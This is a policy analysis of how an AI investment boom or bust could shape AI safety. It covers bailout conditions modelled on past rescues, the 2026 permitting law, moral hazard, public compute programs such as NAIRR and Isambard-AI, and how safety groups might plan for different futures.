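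In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exempted some data center bonds from important rules on securitization, the practice of packaging loans into bonds and selling them to investors. Congress and regulators tightened these rules after the 2008 financial crisis because banks had sold packages of bad mortgages to investors who did not know what was in them. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the exemption makes it easier to spread risky AI debt through the financial system. The exemption also makes data centers cheaper to finance, so if they are right, it could help builders now but leave more lenders in need of rescue later.

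### Whether the new permitting law is a bailout

On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which makes it easier to get federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced it on September 30, and the Senate passed it on November 19. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) described its final passage on December 1 as a major boost for the AI boom. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the fight over it deeply divided Democrats.

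The law sets deadlines for federal environmental reviews and makes permits harder to revoke. It cuts the time allowed to sue over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The bill senators introduced also let federal energy regulators approve power lines they considered to be in the public interest, as DiGangi (2026) explained in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*.

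Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the bill a covert bailout because it would protect AI companies from market discipline without openly spending public money on them. In *Permitting the AI Bubble*, Johnson (2026) matches parts of the bill to three demands in a letter from groups he describes as fronts for the data center industry: faster environmental reviews, limits on states' power to block projects over water quality, and faster approval of power lines.

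Supporters point out that the law also makes data centers pay more. Its sponsors said that data centers would have to cover the full cost of the high-voltage transmission lines that serve them (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion this way, $35 billion more than under current policy, and use it to lower other customers' bills.

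Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) adds that the bill protects households from paying for the grid if a data center closes or never opens. This is close to the protection MacCarthy wanted in place before a crash. But Goggin and colleagues describe some of the protections as policies that states could adopt, so protection may vary by state. In *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026), Cha and Kircher told congressional staff that the bill would speed up data center construction and do little or nothing to make electricity more affordable.

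Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argues that the bill helps data centers but is not an unqualified gift to them, which seems right. "Bailout" is a poor description, because the law also covers pipelines, power lines and public transit, and its sponsors introduced it six weeks before the November market falls, when companies were short of power rather than customers.

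The law would also be unlikely to rescue firms in most kinds of bust, because a faster permit would do little for a neocloud that cannot find a tenant or refinance its debts. Faster permits would help more if financing returned quickly, since developers could then restart canceled projects sooner.

For AI safety, the law is mainly a missed opportunity. The industry badly wanted faster access to power, and Congress asked for higher payments to the grid in return. Neither the law's sponsors nor its critics describe any safety requirement for the AI models that would use the power.

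### How conditions worked in earlier rescues

| Rescue | Public money | Main terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, from 2008 | $205 billion | Shares paying 5 percent a year, warrants, limits on pay and dividends | The Treasury got back more than $225 billion |
| General Motors and Chrysler, 2008–09 | About $62 billion | Bankruptcy, new managers, government ownership of 61 percent of the new GM | Both companies survived, and the Treasury lost about $12 billion |
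| Airlines, 2020–21 | About $54 billion | Temporary ban on layoffs and share buybacks, limits on pay, warrants | Airlines kept most workers, but two laid off more than 32,000 when the first ban ended |
| Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | 9.9 percent of the shares, with no board seat | The stake had gained about 80 percent by the end of the year |

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today, so it lets taxpayers share in a company's recovery. Goldman Sachs received $10 billion in 2008, repaid it the next year and then paid another $1.1 billion to buy back its warrants. Financial terms like these are fairly easy to enforce because both sides can see the share price.

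The banks' promises about behavior were much weaker. They agreed to expand lending, but the Treasury set no target, so it could not tell whether a bank had broken its promise, and it set no penalty for doing so. The limits on executives' pay were clearer, and banks tried to escape them by repaying the government early. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks with highly paid chief executives were more likely to do this. An AI developer could likewise escape a safety condition that ended on repayment.

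The car companies' rescue came with the most demanding conditions. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected GM's and Chrysler's recovery plans, made GM's chief executive resign, and gave Chrysler 30 days to agree on a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat. Fiat started with 20 percent of the new Chrysler and could earn another 5 percent for meeting each of three goals: starting to build an efficient engine in the United States, increasing Chrysler's sales abroad, and producing an American-built car that could travel 40 miles on a gallon of fuel. The goals were specific enough for an outsider to check, and Fiat had met all three by January 2012.

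As a condition of their bailout, the airlines accepted a ban on involuntary layoffs until September 30, 2020. American and United began laying off more than 32,000 workers the next day. They had complied with the condition, but it expired before the pandemic ended. Congress approved more money in December and required airlines that took it to recall the workers they had laid off.

The government's stake in Intel shows that an investment can be profitable for taxpayers and still weaken their influence over how a company uses public money. Intel had been due to receive grants for building chip factories, with some payments tied to its progress. In August 2025 the government exchanged the unpaid grants and money from a related military program for shares. It also gave up its rights to share in profits and reclaim money from an earlier $2.2 billion grant, and agreed to vote with Intel's board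 on most matters.

### Writing a safety condition

A useful condition must specify exactly what the company will do, who will check, and what will happen if the company doesn't comply. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be as hard to enforce as the banks' promise to lend. A contract with a frontier developer could include terms such as those below.

| What the company promises | Who checks | What happens on breach |
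|---|---|---|
| To give outside testers each new frontier model 30 days before release or wide internal use | Testers chosen by a regulator and paid from the rescue money | The company has to withdraw the model until testing is complete, and executives lose that year's bonuses |
| To meet a named security standard for protecting its models from theft | A security firm that tries to break in twice a year | The next payment waits until the company has fixed the problem |
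| To report every three months how it divides its computing among training, experiments and customers | A regulator that compares the report with cloud companies' bills | Daily fines, then a full audit at the company's expense |
| To give 60 days' notice of certain training runs, which a public safety board can forbid | The board's own technical staff, with access to the company's computing records | The government gets more shares at a very low price and can ask a court to stop the run |

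**Outside testing** has to cover models used only inside the company. Testers also need the right to report what they find, since Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from the public. A rescue contract could let a company keep trade secrets out of the public report but require it to give the government the full version.

**A security standard** has to be strict enough to matter but possible to meet. RAND considers its strictest standard impossible at present, so requiring it immediately would put the company in breach. The contract could require a lower standard within six months and a higher one within two years, and let an outside expert change the later deadline.

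**Compute reporting** is the cheapest condition to meet, since developers need records of their computing use for their own budgets. Inspectors could also use the reports to see whether a rescued company was spending public money to race faster against its rivals. A developer could mislabel a training run as running models for customers, but the two usually use chips differently, and inspectors could compare the company's records with a cloud supplier's.

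**A veto over training runs** is the most ambitious condition. A size threshold alone would be a poor trigger, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. The contract could also cover any run in which AI systems design and train their successor with little human supervision. The board should have to decide within 60 days and give written reasons. Otherwise, the company could go ahead.

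The U.S. government already has a similar veto over a steel company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share", which lets it block certain decisions, including some plant closures. That September it kept steel processing going at a plant in Illinois by threatening a veto. But the agreement gives the veto to the president. A president with a veto over AI training could use it to demand models that favored his own party, so an independent board with fixed terms would be safer.

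A government would not want to bankrupt a company it had just rescued. If its only penalty for breaking a safety condition was to stop all payments, managers could ignore small conditions and expect forgiveness. It could instead penalize managers by cutting their bonuses, or shareholders by reducing their stake, and the company could still pay its bills. Intel's contract, for example, lets the government buy up to another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. An AI contract could give the government a similar right if the company broke a safety promise.

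The conditions should also last for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, even if the company repays early. Otherwise the company could repay the government during the next boom and drop the conditions just as its models became more dangerous. The conditions should bind anyone who buys the company or its models.

### Whether the conditions would hold

Officials might have no time to write such a contract during a rescue. In 2008 Congress approved $700 billion for banks two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, and the Treasury's first proposal was about three pages long. Officials can attach detailed safety terms that quickly only if they have a draft ready and know which testers could start work. *Better regulatory infrastructure and clear federal budgeting rules are necessary*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that Block has warned against passing major laws in an emergency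 without enough debate. She suggests deciding in advance when the government will step in.

The government's bargaining power depends on what it would do if the company refused. The Obama administration was able to dismiss GM's chief executive because no private lender would finance GM's bankruptcy. An AI developer's shareholders would also rather accept strict conditions than lose everything. But officials who had already said the company was vital to national security would find it hard to threaten to let it fail. They would have more bargaining power if another developer were ready to take over its models and hire its researchers.

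Researchers have bargaining power too, because many could move to Google or Meta if they disliked the conditions. The government would then have rescued a firm that still had its computers but had lost many of its researchers. That is a reason to choose conditions that safety-minded researchers would welcome, such as outside testing, and to pay staff partly in retention bonuses.

Safety conditions attached to a bailout would apply only to companies that took the money. If the conditions made a rescued developer wait, it could lose customers to less careful rivals. A program that offered cheap loans to the whole industry could bind more developers, as the airline program bound most large airlines, but healthy companies such as Google would have little reason to join. In October 2008 the Treasury pressed even strong banks to take public money so that customers would not pull their money out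 of weak ones, but a similar argument seems unlikely to persuade Google.

A government that owned shares in an AI company might also regulate it more gently. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned American power plants and water utilities, and found that the public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. Most of the public ones belong to local governments that run them directly, so owning a tenth of an AI company would probably have a smaller effect.

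The evidence from GM is less clear. In 2010, while the government owned most of GM, federal safety officials decided not to investigate a defect that stopped airbags from opening. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and later compensated families for 124 deaths caused by the defect, a faulty ignition switch. But the same officials had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any shares, so ownership cannot be the whole explanation. The safest arrangement is to let the Treasury hold the shares, give the inspections to a different agency, and require the Treasury to sell by a fixed date.

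### How an expected rescue invites risk

People take more risks when someone else will pay for the losses, a problem known as moral hazard. A lender normally charges extra interest to cover possible losses. If *p* is the yearly chance of default, *L* the share of the loan that the lender would then lose, and *r* the chance that the government would cover the loss, the lender needs roughly

extra interest = p × L × (1 − r).

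Lenders who expect a government rescue charge less interest, so the expectation alone can help AI firms build more, even if the government never rescues anyone. Suppose a neocloud has an 8 percent chance of defaulting each year, and lenders would lose half their money if it did. They would need 4 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk if they expected no rescue, but only 2 if they thought a rescue was as likely as not. A neocloud that owes $40 billion would then save $800 million a year. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that the expectation of rescue had been worth up to $70 billion to the largest American banks in 2011–12.

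CoreWeave's debt became very expensive to insure in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that lenders to neoclouds were not counting on a rescue. The Nvidia episode may have encouraged shareholders more than lenders.

Expecting a bailout could make the race between developers safer or more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the teams' aversion to losing. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the aversion is 0.8, so the safety level is 0.25. If the teams expect a rescue, their aversion might fall to 0.5, which would raise the safety level to 0.4. But investors might also give more money to weaker developers. If this cut the lead to 0.1, the safety level would fall to 0.2, below the original 0.25.

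Safety conditions would do little to reduce moral hazard among lenders, because the company would bear most of the cost of following them. Lenders and shareholders also need to lose money, so a bailout contract could wipe out most of the old shares and require lenders to absorb part of their losses before the government paid anything.

### The case for refusing any bailout

Critics on the left argue that the government already gives AI companies too much. The AI Now Institute wants the government to reduce these companies' tax breaks and subsidies and rule out a rescue. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands from large technology companies. From this point of view, safety conditions could make a bailout look respectable and leave the same people in charge, whereas a bankruptcy would at least make shareholders bear the losses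 from their mistakes.

Many on the right reach the same conclusion because they distrust government control of business. The libertarian Cato Institute criticized rescues of financial institutions for lacking a clear justification that outsiders could check. Libertarians would object even more to a safety veto, which would let officials decide what research a private company could do. The most convincing objection to rescuing a frontier developer is Sacks's argument that other developers would replace a failed one, which doesn't depend on ideology. Customers of a failed AI developer could usually switch to a competitor within weeks, whereas a bank's failure can freeze payments across the country.

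Block argues that government promises never to rescue anyone "simply are not credible" (quoted in Martin 2012, *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert*). Congress said that one purpose of the Dodd-Frank Act was to end bailouts, and President Obama promised that Americans would never again pay for Wall Street's mistakes (Casey and Posner 2016, *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*). In March 2023 the government still protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those with balances far above the insurance limit. The promise did have some effect, since the bank's shareholders lost their investment and other banks, rather than taxpayers, covered the cost.

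Preparing conditions for a rescue could make one seem more likely and so encourage risk-taking. Block (2012) thinks it is better to set criteria and an open process than to pretend that bailouts are over. Casey and Posner would consider, among other things, how much a company's failure would hurt the economy and how much a rescue would encourage others to take risks. Few frontier developers would pass that test in a bust confined to the AI sector, but large insurers with hidden data center losses might pass it in an economy-wide crash. The government could publish strict terms for any rescue without saying which companies would qualify, so that shareholders would expect to gain little from one.

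A ban on open bailouts could also lead to more hidden ones. Block (2010), in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, expected indirect help to continue even if Congress stopped direct help, and wanted the federal budget to show the cost of that indirect help. A president who had promised no bailout could still offer AI companies tax relief and protection from lawsuits without a safety contract.

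Congress can attach conditions to tax relief. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, many large clean energy projects could claim a 30 percent tax credit if they met rules on wages and training, but only 6 percent if they did not. If Congress gave data centers the tax credit that OpenAI requested, it could reserve the full amount for those whose largest tenants reported their computing and let outsiders test their models.

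## Public computing and public AI projects after a private collapse

A government could let a failing AI company go bankrupt instead of rescuing it, then buy its data centers and run them for the public. The shareholders would still bear their losses, and taxpayers would own something useful. But data centers are expensive to run, even if they were bought cheaply. Their effect on AI safety would depend on who used them and for what.

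### Ramzanali's public cloud

Ramzanali wants Congress to let federally funded research centers buy the data centers of neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles that go bankrupt. These research centers are mainly the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already run large supercomputers. States with their own AI computing clusters could bid too.

The laboratories would run the sites as a public cloud, a government service that competes with private ones at a reasonable price. Ramzanali compares it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, and to public libraries. He suggests building it around the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation (NSF) program that gives researchers access to public and commercial computing. When officials were planning NAIRR, some critics objected that buying time on commercial clouds would strengthen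 a few hyperscalers, a problem that publicly owned data centers would avoid.

Ramzanali also wants the government to fund research that companies drop. Companies fund much of the work on using AI in fields such as medicine, weather forecasting and energy, and they might cut it after a crash because it rarely makes a quick profit. He does not discuss AI safety research here, though companies could cut it for the same reason.

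He warns public bidders not to push up prices. If they overpaid, they would be covertly bailing out the lenders who had financed the boom. Two laboratories could accidentally push up prices by bidding against each other.

### The size of existing public programs

| Program | Public money | Size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | $35 million over five years for an operations center | About 900 research teams and educators served since 2024 | Becoming permanent |
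| AI Research Resource (Britain) | £250 million at first, more than £1 billion pledged | Largest machine has about 5,500 AI chips | Running, close to full |
| AI gigafactories (European Union) | €10 billion planned | Up to seven sites | Choosing companies to build them |

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later (GovExec 2026). The new operations center will run NAIRR's website, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply computing, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026). The center's $35 million is for this coordination rather than for a large new stock of chips. NSF counts more than 25 private partners in the pilot.

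The largest machine Britain's public computing program has bought is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and runs at more than 90 percent of its capacity, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government plans to expand the whole program to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

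The European Union's gigafactories are the most ambitious of the three. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) says each would have 100,000 chips or more, about four times the capacity of the largest EU data center now running. But the sites would grow in two phases, and the EU has money for only the first. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information service, four smaller sites would start with at least as many chips as Europe's leading public AI facility, and three larger ones with up to twice as many. If that facility has about 25,000 chips, as Stan's comparison implies, the seven sites would start with roughly 250,000 in total.

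One private data center comes close to that total. Olson reports that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a SpaceX site in Tennessee, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Computer Weekly describes Isambard-AI as a 5-megawatt facility, while Meta plans about 2,000 megawatts for Hyperion, about 400 times as much.

### Why a cheap purchase is not a cheap program

Suppose a national laboratory buys a 100-megawatt data center in a bankruptcy auction for a tenth of what it cost to build. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, such a site costs about $4.1 billion to build, including $2.8 billion of computing equipment, so the laboratory would pay about $410 million. The table estimates what the laboratory would then need each year, though the staffing and repair figures are guesses.

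| Expense | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $60 per megawatt-hour | $53 million |
| Staff | 150 people at $200,000 each | $30 million |
| Repairs | 3 percent of the equipment's original price | $84 million |
| Replacement equipment | $2.8 billion spread over five years | $560 million |
| Total | | $727 million |

In about seven months, the laboratory would spend as much again as the purchase price. In 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for all of NAIRR, or about $430 million a year, so this one site would cost more than the whole program the task force proposed. New equipment could also cost more than the table assumes. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* gives a construction cost of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt in 2026, compared with about $41 billion in Van Nieuwerburgh's figures.

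The laboratory could save money by never replacing the chips. It would then spend $167 million a year, plus $82 million a year if it spread the purchase price over five years. If cooling used a fifth of the power, the site could run about 63,000 H100 chips. If the chips were in use 90 percent of the time, they would supply roughly 495 million chip-hours a year at about 50 cents each.

That is much cheaper than the average H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour in October 2026. But H100s might also rent for 50 cents in a glut, so the government could get the same computing without buying anything. Ramzanali mentions a related proposal by Nathan and Hsieh for companies to lease their spare computing to government systems. Renting would let the government move to newer chips or stop when it no longer needed them. Buying makes more sense if officials expect prices to recover soon, or if they need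 to control who can enter the data center.

### Access for researchers and small companies

University researchers and startups mostly need modest amounts of computing, help using it and a fair way of sharing it. Older chips are good enough for much of their work. Isambard-AI is free to use, and a government committee ranks the applications. About three-quarters of its computing time goes to academic research, including work on cancer vaccines, and the rest goes to companies.

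The program seems useful. Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87 percent of Isambard-AI's users said they could not otherwise have done their work. An evaluation that Salmon summarizes found that about two-fifths of the British program's users credited it with new innovations, products or services. These users were getting something valuable for free, so they probably overstate the benefit. But the demand is real, since some applicants have asked for ten times as much computing time as was available.

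A program like Britain's Sovereign AI fund would neither reduce competition among frontier developers nor create a serious new competitor. Startups backed by the fund can receive up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million chip-hours on H100s. Even using all of Isambard-AI, such a run would take about a year and a half.

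Cosine, a startup using the machine, is training a language model that British banks could run on their own servers. The banks could use it as a backup if they lost access to an American model, as some foreign customers did in June 2026 when the White House briefly barred them from using two Anthropic models. This makes Britain a little less dependent on American developers but doesn't threaten their lead.

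### Safety research and testing

People who test frontier models need large blocks of computing at short notice, and security strong enough that developers will trust them with unreleased models. A supercomputer that hundreds of university groups share is a poor place to keep a model that foreign spies want to steal. A public cloud could set aside a separate, closely guarded site for testing, or part of a larger site. Britain moved towards this in 2023, when it promised its new AI safety institute priority access to the AI Research Resource.

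This purpose requires much less money than a frontier developer needs. Renting 6,000 H100s for a year costs about $144 million at $2.74 an hour and $26 million at 50 cents. Many governments could afford the lower price, although 6,000 chips would be too few to retrain the largest models from scratch.

This use is the most likely of the three to calm the race. Independent testers could tell a regulator whether a developer's safety claims are true and help rivals trust each other enough to slow down together. But tests will not slow anyone if nobody has the power to delay a model that fails. Some safety research also speeds up the race by making AI more useful. For example, researchers worked on training models with human feedback partly for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT.

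Several governments could share the work. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered an international safety project that would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the developers that needed them, and that developers might not want to share their models. Drawing researchers away would be less of a problem after a crash, because developers would already be laying them off. Access to models might be harder to get, since a struggling company would guard them as its most valuable remaining asset.

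### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. People who call for a "CERN for AI" want governments to pool their money in the same way, but some want a shared research center, while others want a public developer that builds frontier models.

The comparison with CERN has limits. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Governments would find it hard to ignore the military value of a dangerous AI model, and publishing the model would let anyone misuse it. CERN also didn't have to compete with companies for profitable discoveries.

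A public developer would also need much more money than today's programs have. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU plan calls for about $11.4 billion of public money, most of it after 2027. Anthropic spent nearly as much on research computing in the first half of 2026. A stranded 100-megawatt site full of H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under two months, so a public developer might be able to afford one large model, but it would struggle to pay for the years of experiments needed to keep up.

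Whether a public AI project calmed the race would depend on whether it joined the existing developers or replaced some of them. Suppose that, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second developer and 0.5 ahead of the third, and each developer has an aversion to losing of 0.8. The leader's safety level is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

- If a public developer enters in fourth place, the leader's safety level stays at 0.25.
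- If it enters in second place, 0.1 behind the leader, the safety level falls to 0.125.
- If it takes over the top two developers and keeps the leader's capability, its nearest rival is 0.5 behind, and the safety level rises to 0.625.

A well-funded public project that simply competed would therefore be the most dangerous of these. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a program might reduce competition among American companies if it absorbed them, but China would probably respond with one of its own.

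*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one international organization the only place allowed to develop advanced AI, with governments stopping everyone else. This could end the race if the United States and China both joined and inspectors could find secret projects. A crash might make companies less able to resist, and governments could buy a failed developer as a starting point. But the organization would have enormous power, and nobody outside it could check its work by building a comparable model. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson raised a similar concern about merging Western developers and doubted that a merger would clearly reduce racing with China.

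### Whether a crash is a good time to build

A crash would make data centers cheaper. It would also make experienced staff easier to hire, because the share awards that public laboratories cannot match would lose much of their value. Engineers who ran a bankrupt site might stay if a laboratory offered them jobs quickly.

Governments would have less tax revenue, however. US federal revenue fell by about 17 percent in the 2009 fiscal year, after the financial crisis. The federal government can borrow to cover a shortfall, but most states have to balance their budgets. California's 2025 AI safety law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state depends heavily on income taxes from rich residents, whose earnings rise and fall with technology shares, so it could lose the money for the cluster just when chips became affordable.

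Public research funding can increase during a recession. In February 2009 Congress gave NSF an extra $3 billion, almost half its usual yearly budget, in a stimulus law. Congress might fund a public cloud the same way if a plan were ready. But Congress wanted to spend quickly in 2009, and one-time payments like these would not cover a data center's electricity for ten years.

Political interest could be harder to find than money. If voters thought AI had been a costly mistake, lawmakers would struggle to explain why taxpayers should buy what investors no longer wanted. Supporters could present the sites as general scientific computers. That would be true of sites with H100s, which are also good at the high-precision arithmetic that many physics and climate simulations need. But Nvidia's newer B300 does that arithmetic at a small fraction of the H100's speed, because Nvidia designed it for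 AI.

Governments would also have to act fast, because bankruptcy sales usually give only three weeks' notice. Congress rarely approves a new purchase that quickly, so a laboratory could bid in time only if Congress had already given it money and permission. The EU opened its gigafactory competition in July 2026 and expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the first sites operating within 18 months of that, about two years after the competition opened. After a similar delay, many of a bankrupt company's chips would be well behind the best available.

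If the bust were confined to one sector, the government would still have healthy tax revenue to bid against the hyperscalers, but in an economy-wide crash it would also have to pay for unemployment benefits and perhaps bank rescues.

### Programs that depend on private partners

The gigafactories would be the most exposed to a crash. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private companies have to pay for construction, while public bodies promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating countries must buy at least as much as the EU. If a site's computing infrastructure cost €3 billion, the EU would buy up to €510 million of computing time. If the countries bought the same amount, the builders would still need about €2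 billion from other customers to recover that cost.

The rules allow some of those customers to be hyperscalers, which would probably cut their orders in a bust. Some of the builders could also fail. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that includes Nokia and the Swedish telephone company Telia, but also two neoclouds, Nscale and Verda. Because public bodies pay only for computing they receive, taxpayers would lose little money if a builder went bankrupt before its gigafactory opened, but they would be left without the gigafactory.

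The program was already struggling before any crash. Sedlák notes in *Sliby vs. realita* that the European Commission first planned to invest €20 billion of public money, twice the present amount. In October, Economía Digital reported in *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) that the Commission had extended the deadline after receiving no bids. Three weeks remained at the time, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that they had lost interest. The deadline for the larger sites passed on December 3. Bidders for the smaller ones have until February 4, 2027, because some countries need more time to approve their share of the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). €4 billion of the EU's own €5 billion contribution also depends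 on a budget that governments have not yet agreed.

NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company short of cash might end its contribution, but one with thousands of idle chips could let researchers use them at little cost to itself. NAIRR would probably survive a sectoral bust, though researchers might get older chips and less help from the companies' engineers. A partner's bankruptcy would be a bigger threat, since creditors would want to sell or rent out anything valuable.

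Isambard-AI would be the safest, because the British government has already paid for it and a university runs it. Plans for new machines are less secure. In August 2024, in the middle of the AI boom, a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not set aside the money. It revived the Edinburgh project the next year with up to £750 million.

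## Planning AI safety work for both boom and bust

A safety bill, a testing laboratory or a public computing program can take years to prepare, and AI investment could grow or collapse in the meantime. Researchers, campaigners, officials and donors who work on AI safety have limited time and money, so they have to decide how much to spend on what they can achieve during the boom and how much to save for a bust.

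### A worked decision

Suppose a coalition of safety groups is choosing among three plans. It could save its money and political favors until a crash, then campaign for a law. It could push for a law now. Or it could prepare for both a boom and a crash by campaigning for a more modest law now while drafting measures that only a crash would make possible. The table gives each plan an invented score for how much it would reduce the risk from AI in each future.

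| Plan | Continued boom | Sectoral bust | Economy-wide crash | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a crash | 0 | 8 | 5 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Push for a law now | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Prepare for both | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2 |

Waiting for a crash before pushing for a law achieves nothing if the crash never comes. This strategy works best if the bust is limited to the AI industry, because that could create an opening for legislation without making the government desperate for growth. A law passed now would be less useful in a bust, because companies would ask Congress to loosen it as relief.

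The averages assume a 50 percent chance of a continued boom, 30 percent of a sectoral bust and 20 percent of an economy-wide crash. These probabilities are invented too. Preparing for both boom and bust, for example, averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.6.

Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in the same future. If the boom continues, the coalition scores 6 by pushing now and 0 by waiting, so waiting has a regret of 6. Someone who distrusts the probabilities can ignore them and choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Preparing for both is also the best choice by this rule. It isn't the best plan in any one future, but it is never more than 2 points behind the best.

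Compared with preparing for both, pushing now gains 2 points in a boom and loses 3 in either kind of bust. If p is the chance of continued boom, pushing now has the higher average only when

2p > 3(1 − p), or p > 0.6.

Waiting is better than preparing for both boom and bust only if the chance of a continued boom is below about 29 percent, assuming the relative odds of the two kinds of bust stay the same.

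The result also depends on the coalition being able to do two things at once. If divided attention lowered the combined plan's score by one point in every future, its average would fall to 3.6, below that of pushing now. Its largest regret would be 3, still the smallest of the three, so choosing by average and choosing by largest regret would lead to different plans.

Planners face far more than three possible futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that tests each plan against hundreds of possible futures to find where it fails. One future to test is a boom that ends soon after a law passes. According to Hashim and colleagues, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, companies might not have to follow most of it until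 the end of 2028, when investment might be in a bust.

### Measures that help in every future

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates policies that are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives from policies that make sense only if it arrives on a particular schedule. Planners can likewise separate measures that are worth having in both a boom and a bust from measures that make sense in only one of them.

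Drafted bills are useful in all three futures because lawmakers can take up a finished text whenever they have the votes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, announced an outline on November 19, while AI shares were falling. The three members had a draft of the SAFE AI Act about two weeks later. But drafting a bill does not guarantee a vote. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

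A law also has to keep working when prices change. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that California's vetoed 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. A glut of chips could also bring the cost of even a 10²⁶-operation training run below such a threshold, leaving the model uncovered. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers and update the definition.

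**Trained regulators and independent testers** take years to assemble. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later. A bust would make experts easier to hire, though a government short of revenue might freeze hiring. Testing organizations that depend on fees from developers could lose their income in a bust, so they would need some public money. Two of the bills in Congress rely on independent organizations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

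**Reporting rules and whistleblower protections** impose little burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. California's whistleblower protections for catastrophic risks cover only employees whose job is to deal with those risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. Such protection could matter more in a bust, when developers would be laying off people who knew about unreleased models.

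Security is worth paying for because a thief can steal a trained model in a boom or a bust. A developer close to bankruptcy might also cut its security staff.

Other proposals are similar. *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, lists more expertise in public bodies as one option. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that ministries, courts and regulators monitor AI capabilities, under rules that would stay usable whether progress slowed, continued or sped up.

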